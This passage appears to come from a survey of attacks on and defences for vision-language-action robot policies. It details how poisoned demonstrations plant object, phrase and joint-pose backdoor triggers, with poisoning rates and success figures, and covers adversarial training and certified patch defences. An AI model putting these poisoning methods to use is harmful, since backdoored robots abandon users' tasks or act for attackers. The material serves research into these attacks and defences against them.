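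Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, studied this kind of attacker. When a particular object is in view, their attack, GoBA, makes a robot abandon the user's task and pick up that object.

### What a poisoned demonstration contains

To record a poisoned demonstration, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues added a box with a toxic-warning label to the simulated scene. They left the instruction unchanged, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", but the person steering the arm picked up the box and put it on the right side of the table.

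The victim trains on the mixture with the usual imitation loss, which now has two parts:

L(θ) = −Σ_clean log π(a | o, ℓ) − Σ_poisoned log π(a* | o⁺, ℓ)

Here o⁺ is an observation that includes the box, and a* is the attacker's movement. The instruction ℓ is the same in both parts, so the policy can lower both only by choosing its task based on whether the box is present.

The main experiments use a 10% poisoning rate, which the researchers round down to five poisoned demonstrations alongside the 50 clean ones for each task, or 50 poisoned demonstrations per suite.

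### Trying and succeeding

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues sort triggered episodes into three levels. At level 1, the gripper touches no object. At level 2, the robot attempts the attacker's goal but fails to pick up the object or put it in the right place. At level 3, it achieves the goal.

| Average over four suites | Clean success, unpoisoned policy | Clean success, poisoned policy | Level 1 (touches nothing) | Level 2 (tries) | Level 3 (completes) |
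|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 94.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 79.6% | 2.5% | 37.2% | 58.4% |

π0 failed the user's task in 100% of triggered episodes and OpenVLA in 98.9%, but the levels show that OpenVLA often went for the box without delivering it. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues note that the attack works better on flow-matching policies. However, OpenVLA also fails about a fifth of its ordinary tasks, so it may be worse at carrying out whatever it has learned.

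Poisoning didn't lower the average clean success rate of either policy. The extra data probably didn't cause the slight increases, because the figures for the unpoisoned policies match results published by other teams, which may have trained their policies differently.

### Changing the trigger object

In further tests on OpenVLA and the Object suite, the trigger was a packet of cookies, and its appearance affected how often the attack succeeded. The robot completed the attacker's goal in 62.3% of episodes with the original packaging, 66.7% with black, 73.1% with random noise and 77.3% with plain white.

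The trigger's size mattered much less, unlike with adversarial patches. The robot carried out the attacker's goal in 52.0% of episodes with a packet at 0.1% of the original volume (a tenth of the length in each direction), 49.3% with the normal size, and 47.7% with a packet 1.5 times as long. A larger patch has more influence because it has to disrupt a network that was never trained to respond to it. A backdoor trigger only has to be recognisable, because the network has been trained to respond to it.

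These three figures are lower than those for packaging because the attacker's goal was different. In the size test, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues had the robot move the user's object to a new place, so that the results would not depend on how easy each packet was to grasp. With this goal, the robot touched nothing in 29.6% of episodes when the normal packet was present, compared with about 2% or less when the goal was to pick up the packet.

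How easily the robot can grasp the trigger also affects the outcome. With a knife, which the human operators found the hardest object to pick up, the robot completed the goal in 25.6% of episodes and tried and failed in another 59.0%. A better gripper or a more capable policy could turn some of those failures into successes.

The learned response is fairly specific to the trigger used in training. A policy trained with one size of packet generally didn't respond to the others. The plain-coloured versions didn't activate each other's backdoors, but the original and noisy packaging did, with success rates of 48% to 57%.

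Extra copies of the trigger lowered the completion rate. Adding a second packet far from the first reduced it from 62.3% to 55.0%, and adding a third close to the first reduced it to 27.2%. In many of these failures, the arm picked up the right packet and then stopped moving. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the neighbouring packet made it look as if the first was still on the table. If so, the robot is responding to each new camera image rather than replaying a memorised path, and the attack depends on the same camera feedback that could help the robot recover from it.

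### Looking for poisoned recordings

Someone who downloads a dataset could check it for poisoned demonstrations before training. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues compared where the arm finishes in each demonstration, since the attacker usually wants it to finish somewhere else. With a simple clustering method, they found every poisoned demonstration that ended at the attacker's new location, with no false alarms.

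Checking end positions found none of the poisoned demonstrations when the attacker's goal was to put the cookies in the basket, where the soup belongs. Its accuracy was still 82.5%, but only because about that share of the test data was clean. The method is therefore useful against only some goals. *TMT*, a 2026 detector whose tests include GoBA, instead looks for the backdoor while the robot is running.

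### A different sequence for each task

BackdoorVLA, which Li, Zhao and colleagues developed for their AttackVLA benchmark, combines two triggers, a popcorn container in the scene and the word "magic" between asterisks in the instruction. For each task, they randomly chose a target movement sequence from the same LIBERO suite. The attack counts as successful only if the robot carries out that sequence.

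They argue that backdoors suit this aim better than adversarial attacks do, because training can teach the policy new behavior. An attack such as TRACO can only steer the robot towards a task it can already do. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, or about two per task.

| Attacker's sequence completed | Object only | Phrase only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.4% | 86.4% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 46.8% | 58.7% | 51.6% |
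| π0-fast | 41.5% | 55.0% | 48.2% |

The phrase worked better without the object. Li, Zhao and colleagues think that the two triggers interfere with each other during training. The object was weakest on the Goal suite, where it triggered the attacker's sequence in 5.3% of OpenVLA's episodes, while the phrase did so in all of them. Tasks in this suite share the same objects, so a policy has to rely on the instruction to tell the tasks apart, and a new item on the table may have little effect on its actions.

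GoBA's box nevertheless worked on the Goal suite, in 53% of episodes with OpenVLA and 97% with π0. GoBA may have succeeded because its goal is the same for every task, so the policy can ignore the instruction once the box appears. BackdoorVLA's container has to trigger a different sequence for each instruction, which is harder to learn from two examples.

The attack also succeeded less often on longer tasks. With both triggers, the three policies completed the attacker's sequence in 28% of episodes on the Long suite, compared with 82% on the Object suite. The study reports 48% for π0-fast in its main results but 43% at the same poisoning rate in a separate test, so small differences between its results mean little.

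In a test on a real Franka arm, two backdoored π0-fast models had to put a blue cup on a plate. When the scene contained a blue cube and the instruction contained the phrase, they carried out the attacker's sequence in an average of 50% of trials. For one model, this meant putting a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, and for the other, putting it on the plate. The clean success rate was 60%.

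Li, Zhao and colleagues also tried some general-purpose defences on OpenVLA. Adding noise to the images or making small changes to the text had no effect on the attack. Adding a protective sentence to the instruction stopped the attack completely but also prevented the robot from completing any normal task.

### Backdoors compared with test-time attacks

AttackVLA also compares backdoors with attacks that don't change the model's weights, including the text attack of Jones and colleagues, listed as RoboGCG. TabVLA is a backdoor that forces the gripper open, and its trigger in this comparison is the word "carefully".

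| Average rate over four suites | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMA patch | User's task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
| RoboGCG text | Arm stays still | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0% |
| FreezeVLA image | Arm stays still | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| BadVLA backdoor, pixel trigger | User's task fails | 100% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| TabVLA backdoor, text trigger | Arm stays still | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
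| BackdoorVLA | Attacker's sequence completed | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

The test-time attacks lose strength from one policy to the next, while the two simpler backdoors work almost equally well on all three. This is partly because a patch has to exploit a weakness the policy already has, and these differ between policies. A backdoor attacker has access to the training data and can train the weakness into each policy, so the policy's design matters less.

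The table can't rank the attacks because their definitions of success differ. BackdoorVLA has the lowest success rates of the three backdoors, but it is the only attack in the table whose success means the robot did a whole task for the attacker.

### The arm's starting pose as a trigger

Unlike image classifiers, many robot policies also receive the angles of the arm's joints. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this input as the trigger in *State Backdoor*, so the backdoor activates when the arm starts a task from a particular pose. They imagine the attacker as a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to reset the joints.

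The attacker needs access to the training data but not to the victim's model. Using a surrogate, they search for a change t to the six joint angles that minimises

O(t) = λ₁·f₁(t) + λ₂·f₂(t) + λ₃·p(t)

Here f₁ is the surrogate's loss on the poisoned demonstrations, f₂ is its loss on the clean ones, and p is a penalty for large changes to the pose. The terms conflict because a policy may not respond to a tiny change, while a large one looks unnatural. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients because it tests a group of candidates, keeps the best and varies them for the next round.

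State Backdoor aims only to make the task fail. Each poisoned demonstration reverses the correct movements, replacing each action a with −a. When Guo, Jiang and colleagues used random movements instead, the average attack success rate on SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, fell from 90% to 71%, and the clean success rate fell from 91% to 75%. This supports the idea that a backdoor is easier to plant when the wrong movements follow a consistent pattern.

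The experiments covered five policies on five tasks with a real SO-101 arm. Each task had 100 demonstrations, ten of which were poisoned at the usual rate of 10%. When the arm started from the trigger pose, between 89.5% and 98.3% of attacks succeeded. Without the trigger, success rates stayed within about four percentage points of those of the unpoisoned policies.

BadVLA, which uses a visual trigger, reached only 54% to 76% on the same arm, although the two attacks were about equally strong in LIBERO. This fits the researchers' explanation that changes in lighting and viewpoint weaken visual triggers in the real world but don't affect joint readings.

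The main results don't include an unpoisoned policy that starts from the trigger pose, so some failures may come from the unfamiliar pose rather than the backdoor. Some simulated results are also hard to interpret. On the Long suite, a poisoned version of ACT, a small imitation policy, failed 51.7% of clean episodes, yet the attack success rate was 45.7%. Either the trigger had no effect there or the rate leaves out failures that would have happened anyway.

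The joint readings may not carry the trigger in every case. OpenVLA normally receives only an image and an instruction, but State Backdoor worked on it in more than 92% of trials. The pose must have reached OpenVLA either through the camera's view of the arm or through an added input. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time when image quality was reduced to 50%, but this doesn't rule out the camera, because compression wouldn't hide the position of a whole arm.

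A starting-pose trigger also disappears as soon as the arm moves, unlike a box on the table. The attack may continue because the first reversed movements take the arm into positions that only the poisoned demonstrations cover, so the policy has nothing else to imitate there. Since each action determines what the policy observes next, the closed loop would then sustain the attack without the trigger.

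### How many demonstrations it takes

Poisoning rates sound abstract, but LIBERO's datasets are small enough to count. These are the results for OpenVLA, with GoBA tested on a single suite and BackdoorVLA averaged over four:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned demonstrations per suite | Attacker's goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA | 10% | 50 | 84.9% |
| GoBA | 2% | 10 | 66.5% |
| GoBA | 1% | 5 | 22.9% |
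| BackdoorVLA | 10% | about 50 | 75.7% |
| BackdoorVLA | 4% | about 20 | 75.4% |
| BackdoorVLA | 2% | about 10 | 61.1% |

At a 2% poisoning rate, GoBA adds one poisoned demonstration to each task's 50 clean ones, and the robot still completes the attacker's goal in two-thirds of episodes. *SilentDrift*, the red-dot backdoor that makes the arm miss its target, used the same rate. One demonstration has a large effect because it contains an image and a movement for every recorded moment of the task, which gives the model many training examples rather than the single one a labelled picture provides.

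At a 1% poisoning rate, only five of the ten tasks contain a poisoned demonstration, and Zhou, Xiao and colleagues found that the trigger redirected the robot only in those five. The 22.9% average therefore reflects about 46% in the poisoned tasks and zero in the others. The policy had learned to fetch the object only in certain scenes.

### Redirecting the robot with five demonstrations in 500

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports much better results for the attacker at the same poisoning rate. In the Spatial suite, five poisoned demonstrations among 495 clean ones made OpenVLA-OFT complete the attacker's task, putting a cup on a plate, in 86.4% of triggered episodes. The clean success rate was 95.2%, compared with a published 97.6% for the unpoisoned policy. Across four policies and four suites, the robot completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2% of episodes.

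The five demonstrations came from five different tasks, but the tests covered all ten equally. If the backdoor had worked only in the poisoned tasks, as GoBA's did, the rate couldn't have exceeded 50%. The rate was higher, so the backdoor must also have worked in tasks with no poisoned demonstration.

This attack requires more than poisoned data, however. Huang, Chen and their co-authors assume an attacker who has the policy's weights and controls its fine-tuning. The attacker first optimises the cup's surface pattern, size and position to attract the policy's attention, draw it away from the user's object and make the movements the attacker wants more likely.

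During fine-tuning, the attacker trains two sets of LoRA weights, one on clean demonstrations and the other on poisoned ones. This reduces the gradient interference that Chen, Long and colleagues had described. In ordinary mixed training, the clean and poisoned gradients pointed in partly opposite directions 68% of the time, compared with 38% under the new method. A correction limits the damage to clean tasks, and the attacker then merges both sets into the policy.

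| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial suite, 1% poisoned | Attacker's task completed | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cup, special training | 20.4% | 95.2% |
| Optimised cup, one shared set of LoRA weights | 68.8% | 89.2% |
| Optimised cup, special training | 86.4% | 95.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the cup. The second row is closest to what an attacker could achieve by publishing a dataset, but the attacker would still need the weights of a similar policy to design the cup. The training in that row may also have kept the extra attention losses, which an ordinary user wouldn't apply.

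In the same study, reruns of GoBA and BackdoorVLA at a 1% poisoning rate made the robot complete the attacker's task in an average of only 13% and 15.5% of episodes, respectively. Both attacks almost always made the arm approach the cup. On OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA's success rate then fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the cup and releasing it, and BackdoorVLA's fell by 45 points between releasing it and placing it stably. A few poisoned demonstrations can apparently teach the robot where to go first, but not how to finish the task from all the positions it may reach on the way.

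The comparison favours the new method because, on OpenVLA-OFT, the older attacks started from the base model and trained for 50,000 updates, while the new attack started from a policy that had already learned the clean tasks. In the rerun, GoBA's clean success on the Long suite was 58%, compared with a published 94.5% for the unpoisoned policy. Five altered demonstrations are unlikely to cause such a drop, so the reruns of the older attacks may have been undertrained.

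To test the attack on a real robot arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on four tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. With a blue cup in the scene, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials (95% confidence interval about 47% to 68%) and failed the user's task in 72. In clean trials, it completed the user's task 48 times out of 80, compared with 50 for a policy trained only on clean data.

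### A fixed number or a fixed share

Souly and colleagues found that, for language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. If the same is true of robot policies, adding clean demonstrations wouldn't weaken the attack. None of the studies described here tests this, because they vary the number of poisoned demonstrations while keeping the amount of clean data about the same, so the share changes too.

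Two observations suggest that clean data could weaken a robot backdoor. The gradients from clean and poisoned data conflict. BackdoorVLA's success rate also rose at first during training and then fell, which Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute to the growing influence of the clean demonstrations. Neither observation shows what would happen with a larger dataset.

To test whether a backdoor depends on the share or the number of poisoned demonstrations, researchers could keep the poisoned ones at, say, ten and increase the clean ones from 500 to 5,000 and then 50,000. The answer matters most for the large datasets that developers use to train base policies, such as the 970,000 episodes used for OpenVLA. If a backdoor needs a 2% share, an attacker would have to contribute more than 19,000 of those episodes, but ten might be enough if only the number matters.

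## Adversarial training of robot policies

Developers can't train against a backdoor trigger they don't know about, but they can prepare a policy for perturbations and patches by including them in training. Each round of adversarial training searches for the change to the input that most alters the policy's action and adjusts the weights θ so that the policy acts correctly despite it:

min over θ:  E[ max over δ:  ‖π(o + δ) − a‖² ]

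Here o is the observation, δ is any change to o within a fixed limit, and a is the demonstrated action. If the demonstrator moved the arm by 0.2 and the worst δ makes the policy output −0.1, the squared error is 0.09, and the update to the weights θ reduces it. The search for the worst δ then starts again, because the new weights have different weaknesses.

Altering the image doesn't move the arm or the objects, so the demonstrated action is still correct. This reasoning fails if a patch hides the object the robot needs to see.

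### Worst cases for images and actions

Guo and colleagues, whose benchmark had rated π0 as the most robust of the policies they tested, also developed a training method called RobustVLA. To avoid computing gradients through all ten of π0's steps, it searches for the worst case with π0's training loss, which looks at a single point on the path from noise to action. The full objective has three parts:

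L = L_clean + λ_in · L_in + λ_out · L_out

L_clean is the usual loss on undisturbed data. The idea of keeping it as a separate term comes from TRADES, a 2019 method for classifiers. Guo and colleagues set both λ weights to 1.

L_in is the same loss with a disturbed observation o′:

L_in = ‖v(A(τ), o′) − (A − ε)‖²

To produce o′, the method first applies one kind of disturbance, such as dead pixels, a rotated image or a reworded instruction. It then searches for the pixel change that raises the loss most, taking three small steps along the gradient and clipping the change to at most 8/255 per colour value, and adds the result to the image.

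L_out changes the demonstrated action instead of the observation. It adds an offset δ of up to 0.03 to each number in A, so the target velocity becomes A + δ − ε. Let e be the network's velocity error before the offset. If we ignore the offset's small effect on the network's input, the new error is e − δ. The worst offset has the opposite sign to e, which for a single number gives

max (e − δ)² = (|e| + 0.03)² = e² + 0.06·|e| + 0.0009

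An error of 0.02 would normally give a loss of 0.0004, but now gives 0.0025. L_out therefore penalizes the network's remaining errors more heavily, and Guo and colleagues describe it as a penalty on examples that the policy fits badly. Training with L_out doesn't teach the robot to recover from a wrong movement, because the observation still shows the arm where the demonstrator had it.

The method also works for OpenVLA, where the offset may only move an action within its original bin or into a neighbouring one.

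### Choosing which disturbance to train on

Training on every kind of disturbance at every step would be slow, and some kinds are easier to learn than others. Guo and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. At training step n, the method picks the disturbance i with the highest score:

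score(i) = r(i) + α·√(ln n / n_i)

The reward r(i) is the amount by which disturbance i raises the loss, on a normalised scale, and n_i is the number of times training has used it. The second term raises the score of rarely used disturbances. With α = 1 and n = 100, a disturbance with a reward of 0.5 used 50 times scores about 0.80. One with a reward of 0.1 used four times scores about 1.17, so the method picks that one.

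The bandit rule accounts for about half of the improvement on π0. Average success under the 17 disturbances was 76.6% with the full method, 69.3% without the rule and 62.6% for ordinary π0. Training π0 on randomly chosen input disturbances, without the other parts of the method, didn't help (61.8%).

### Large gains on disturbed images

| Average success in LIBERO | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with RobustVLA |
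|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered actions (5 kinds) | 44.5% | 53.3% | 17.7% | 25.4% |
| Altered images (6 kinds) | 62.6% | 90.0% | 29.7% | 53.8% |
| Altered surroundings (3 kinds) | 74.8% | 76.9% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| Altered instructions (3 kinds) | 80.9% | 88.5% | 55.4% | 66.4% |
| All 17 | 62.6% | 76.6% | 34.4% | 47.6% |

π0's clean success rate hardly changed, from 96.0% to 95.5%. Guo and colleagues don't report clean success for OpenVLA. Their headline gains of 12.6 and 10.4 points are slightly smaller than those in the table because they compare RobustVLA with BYOVLA, a method that uses other AI models to edit distracting regions out of the camera image.

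Most of the improvement is on the image tests, which resemble the training. The training did not include external pushes, and π0's success rate under them rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

On a real FR5 arm, all the policies completed every undisturbed trial. In one task with 25 demonstrations, π0 completed 37.5% of disturbed trials and RobustVLA completed 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 65% and 95%. The gap narrowed from 55 to 30 percentage points with more data, so robustness training may help most when demonstrations are scarce.

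RobustVLA searches for harmful pixel changes during training, but none of the tests used an optimised patch, so the results don't show whether the trained policy would withstand an attack such as DRIFT.

### Fine-tuning only the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues trained directly against patches when they developed a defence for their EDPA attack. Since EDPA works by disrupting the encoder's features, they fine-tune only the encoder E and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. The loss compares its features with those of a frozen copy of the original encoder, E₀:

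L = ½·‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + ½·‖E(x with patch) − E₀(x)‖²

The first half keeps the features of clean images unchanged so the language model can still use them. The second half makes a patched image produce the same features as the clean one. The attack keeps running during fine-tuning, and the encoder trains on every intermediate version of the patch. The patch restarts from random noise after every 1,000 updates so that the encoder doesn't adapt to a single pattern.

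Unlike RobustVLA, which measures success by the robot's movement, this defence measures it by the encoder's features, so it needs no demonstrated actions. However, it may also train the encoder to preserve features that don't affect the movement. If the patch hides an object, the loss trains the encoder to reproduce features of something that is no longer visible, and Xu and colleagues warn that this could harm the encoder.

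| Average failure rate of OpenVLA | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random patch | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |

The fine-tuning nearly eliminated the effect of a random patch, but optimised patches still made most episodes fail. On the Long suite, the failure rate under EDPA was 91.2%. The fine-tuning also gave some protection against UADA and UPA, which the encoder had not trained on. Without a patch, the failure rate rose slightly on average, but the change ranged from a 4.1-point decrease on Goal to a 5.3-point increase on Object.

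### Reusing robustness from other tasks

A company that trains separate policies for many tasks would have to repeat this fine-tuning for each one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested whether robustness learned on some tasks can protect a policy for another. They fine-tuned the encoders of two OpenVLA-OFT policies against EDPA patches, one for the Spatial suite and one for the Object suite. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives an update vector for each policy:

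Δᵢ = θᵢ(robust) − θᵢ(original)

They then added an update to the encoder of a policy for the Goal or Long suite, without further training. This works only when the encoders have the same architecture and started from the same weights, so that each number in the update corresponds to the same part of both encoders.

Averaging two updates makes the result shorter if they point in different directions. For two updates of length r with a cosine c between them, the average has length

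r·√((1 + c)/2)

The Spatial and Object updates had a mean length of 10.6 and a cosine similarity of 0.094, so averaging them gives an update of length about 7.84. Zhang and colleagues rescale this averaged update to 10.6, multiplying it by about 1.35, without changing its direction.

All the policies were tested with patches in both camera images. The fixed patches were made for the undefended policy, while the adaptive attack used new patches optimised against each defended policy.

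| Success of OpenVLA-OFT | Goal, no patch | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, no patch | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update only | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Rescaled average | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
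| Fine-tuned on the suite itself | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

A single borrowed update provided substantial protection, so the two suites must share some of the weakness that EDPA exploits. The rescaled average did nearly as well as fine-tuning on the target suite. Small changes in its length made little difference, since multiplying by 1.25 or 1.41 gave results within about five points, but multiplying by 2 lowered clean success to 86.4% on Goal and 76.8% on Long.

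The adaptive attack shows how much testing against a fixed patch can overstate a defence's robustness. On the Long suite, the attack nearly halved the success rate of the policy fine-tuned on that suite. A stronger attack might reduce it further, because Zhang and colleagues optimised the patches for the two cameras separately.

As with classifiers, training against one kind of attack, EDPA, gave little protection against another. With updates from EDPA training, OpenVLA completed 59.2% of Goal episodes under EDPA but only 2.0% under AGSD, a patch attack that targets the model's attention. With updates from another training method, SARF, it completed about 72% under either attack. SARF and AGSD come from the same earlier paper, so this broader protection may not extend to attacks that SARF's developers didn't have in mind.

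The last test used π0 on a real PiPER arm, with 100 trials for each of four tasks under each condition. The policy completed 68.0% of trials without a patch and 20.3% with a printed EDPA patch. Updates taken from two other tasks raised success under the patch to 45.8%, recovering a little over half of the loss. Fine-tuning on the task itself raised it to 48.5%. The physical tests did not include an adaptive attack. They also did not include the defended policies without a patch, so it is unknown whether the defence lowers normal success on the real arm.

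### A bound that permits both

Researchers often expect robustness to come at the expense of normal performance. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, presents a theorem that is meant to establish such a trade-off for every VLA policy:

I(A\*; A) + I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ) ≤ H(A\*) + I(X; X̃)

A\* is the expert's action, and A and Ã are the policy's actions for the clean observation X and the perturbed observation X̃ = X + δ. Mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the entropy H(A\*) measures the uncertainty about the expert's action. Tai calls the first term capability and the next two robustness.

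The theorem assumes actions come from a finite set, as with OpenVLA's action bins, or that the robot rounds them to a finite precision. It also assumes the attacked action depends only on the perturbed observation and randomness unrelated to the attack.

The bound is the sum of two limits. The policy's action can't give more information about the expert's action than the expert's action contains, so capability is at most H(A\*). Processing an image can't add information, so the two actions can't share more information than the two images do, which is I(X; X̃), and subtracting I(A; δ) can't raise the total.

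But the two limits are separate. If one quantity can't exceed 3 and another can't exceed 5, their sum can't exceed 8, yet raising one doesn't force the other down. Tai gives an example that reaches both limits at once, in which the correct action is a copy of the observation and the noise is unrelated to it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a policy that is both highly capable and highly robust, or show that improving robustness must reduce capability.

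Current policies are also far from the bound. For OpenVLA with a pixel limit of 4/255, Tai estimates the bound at about 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Measured capability was between 2.7 and 9.0 nats, depending on the suite, and robustness was between 0.9 and 1.5 nats. A tighter bound based on the encoder's features is 86 to 142 nats at a pixel limit of 8/255, with at least 79 nats unused. The bound held in all 308 of Tai's test settings, which is unsurprising given these gaps.

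Mutual information is also a poor substitute for task success. If an attack reversed every movement exactly, the normal action could still be recovered exactly from the attacked one, so I(A; Ã) would be as high as possible even though the robot failed its task.

### The measured cost

Tai writes that adversarial fine-tuning typically costs 5 to 15% of clean accuracy but gives no source for this range. The experiments described here mostly found smaller losses:

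| Average clean success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RobustVLA, π0 | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Xu and colleagues' encoder fine-tuning, OpenVLA | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Rescaled update, OpenVLA-OFT (Goal and Long) | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Rescaled update, OpenVLA (Goal and Long) | 66.5% | 63.3% |
| Rescaled update, π0 (Goal and Long) | 87.4% | 84.3% |

Clean success can fall further on individual suites. On the Long suite, π0's clean success dropped from 81.0% to 75.8% with the rescaled update, and to 71.0% with the Spatial update alone. A drop in Tai's range is therefore possible but not inevitable.

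The drop in clean success also depends on how large the perturbations in training are allowed to be. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit on action offsets from 0.03 to 0.06, π0's clean success rate fell from 95.5% to 93.9%, and its success rate under altered actions didn't improve.

### Robust to lighting, insensitive to colour

An average success rate reveals a lost ability only if the test tasks require that ability. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found an example in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, where they trained SmolVLA to withstand changes in lighting.

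The FLARE attack shines a spotlight on the robot's workspace. It searches for the colour, intensity, height and beam angle that push the arm furthest off its normal path, using only the robot's behaviour, without gradients. SmolVLA normally completed 81.2% of Spatial episodes, 89.4% of Object episodes and 58.4% of Long episodes. Under the optimised spotlight, it completed none. Even random spotlights reduced success to between 8% and 22%.

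The obvious defence is to vary the colours of the training images. Watanabe and colleagues changed the hue to any value and varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. They chose these changes at random instead of searching for the worst case, so the method approximates adversarial training but takes less computation. It appeared to work very well. Success under the optimised spotlight rose to 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2%. Clean success barely changed on the Spatial and Object suites, but fell by eight points on Long.

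Given greyscale images, the original policy completed 10% of Object episodes and none on the other two suites. The policy with the new training did about as well as in colour, completing 90.5% of Object episodes. It had learned to ignore colour, which rarely lowers its score on LIBERO because few of the tasks require a robot to tell apart objects of the same shape.

On a real SO-101 arm, the robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. Under normal lighting, the ordinary policy succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials, and the policy trained with varied colours in 48.8%. The second policy was practically guessing the colour, since it succeeded in 39 trials and grasped the wrong ball in 37 of the other 41.

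ChromaGuard, the proposed solution, varies the same image properties but leaves the hue unchanged. With ChromaGuard, SmolVLA picked the right ball in 95.0% of trials under normal lighting and 88.8% under the spotlight. On a task that didn't depend on colour, it matched the other trained policy, with 67.5% success under attack.

The evidence for π0.5 is weaker. Under normal lighting, it succeeded at the ball task 47.5% of the time with ordinary training, 40.0% with varied colours and 51.3% with ChromaGuard, and these differences are within the margin of error. π0.5 often chose the wrong ball even with ordinary training, so it had less colour sensitivity to lose.

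RobustVLA's colour disturbance doesn't change hue, so it may avoid this problem. But the same reasoning applies to any property that training varies at random. A policy that learns to ignore rotation, for example, could do well in LIBERO and still fail at a task where the angle of an object matters.

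## Certifying a whole episode against patches

A certified defence has a proof that it works against every attack within stated limits, whereas adversarial training can fail against a better attack. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on the UPA-RFAS patch, adapted a certified defence to VLA policies in *CertVLA*. They assume that the attacker can fill one region of the camera image with any content, as long as the region fits inside a square of P by P pixels.

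### Hiding a patch without knowing where it is

The method builds on an earlier defence for image classifiers. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, slide a blank square, or mask, across the image in fixed steps. If the mask is M pixels wide and moves s pixels at a time, at least one position hides the whole patch, provided that

P ≤ M − s + 1

If a mask is 75 pixels wide and moves 38 pixels at a time, its first position along one side of the image covers pixels 0 to 74 and its second covers pixels 38 to 112. A 38-pixel patch that starts at pixel 37 ends at pixel 74, so the first position hides it. If the patch starts at pixel 38, the second position hides it. A 224-pixel image needs five positions along each side, or 25 masks.

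PatchCleanser then compares the classifier's labels for the masked images. For a clean photograph of a dog, they usually all agree. If a patch makes the classifier label the photograph "cat", the image whose mask hides the patch will probably still be labelled "dog". For each mask whose label differs from the majority, PatchCleanser keeps that mask in place and adds every possible second mask in turn. If the first mask hides the patch, the label should remain "dog" with every second mask. If it doesn't, one of the second masks will hide the patch and the label should change. PatchCleanser accepts a minority label only if it stays the same with every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label.

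PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, because no patch of the assumed size can then change the final answer. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image.

### Movements that agree closely enough

Labels can be checked for an exact match, but robot movements are continuous. If one masked image leads to a movement of 0.200 and another to 0.203, the arm does practically the same thing. A defence that required exact agreement would reject almost every picture. A single fixed tolerance wouldn't work well either, because a mask over an empty corner should change the movement much less than a mask over the bowl.

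CertVLA measures the disagreement between two movements as

d(A, B) = average of |A − B| / η(B)

B is the movement predicted with one mask in place, and A is the movement predicted after adding a second mask. The scale η(B) is the largest possible difference from B, as in Wang and colleagues' normalised action discrepancy. The average covers every number in the actions the robot will execute before its next picture. If the range is −1 to 1, B is 0.2 and A is 0.14, then η(B) is 1.2 and the disagreement is 0.06 / 1.2 = 0.05.

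To find out how much disagreement is normal, Lu, Peng and colleagues run the policy on clean episodes and record d for each first mask i and second mask j. The 95th percentile for each pair becomes its scale Q. They then divide by it:

z(i, j) = d(A with masks i and j, A with mask i) / Q(i, j)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For a pair of masks over an empty corner, Q might be 0.02, so a disagreement of 0.05 gives a z of 2.5. For a pair that covers the bowl, Q might be 0.10, and the same disagreement gives a z of only 0.5.

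While the robot runs, CertVLA predicts a movement with one mask in place and compares it with the predictions made when each possible second mask is added. If no z exceeds a threshold τ, the robot executes the one-mask movement. Otherwise, CertVLA repeats the check with a different first mask. If no first mask passes, the robot executes the movement with the lowest score found, and the episode loses its certificate.

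### Forty checks in one episode

An episode of 320 actions, executed in chunks of eight, requires 40 such decisions. If each passes 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 40 pass in only

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

of episodes. The original OpenVLA doesn't use chunks, so it would need 320 decisions for the same episode and would pass all of them only 4% of the time.

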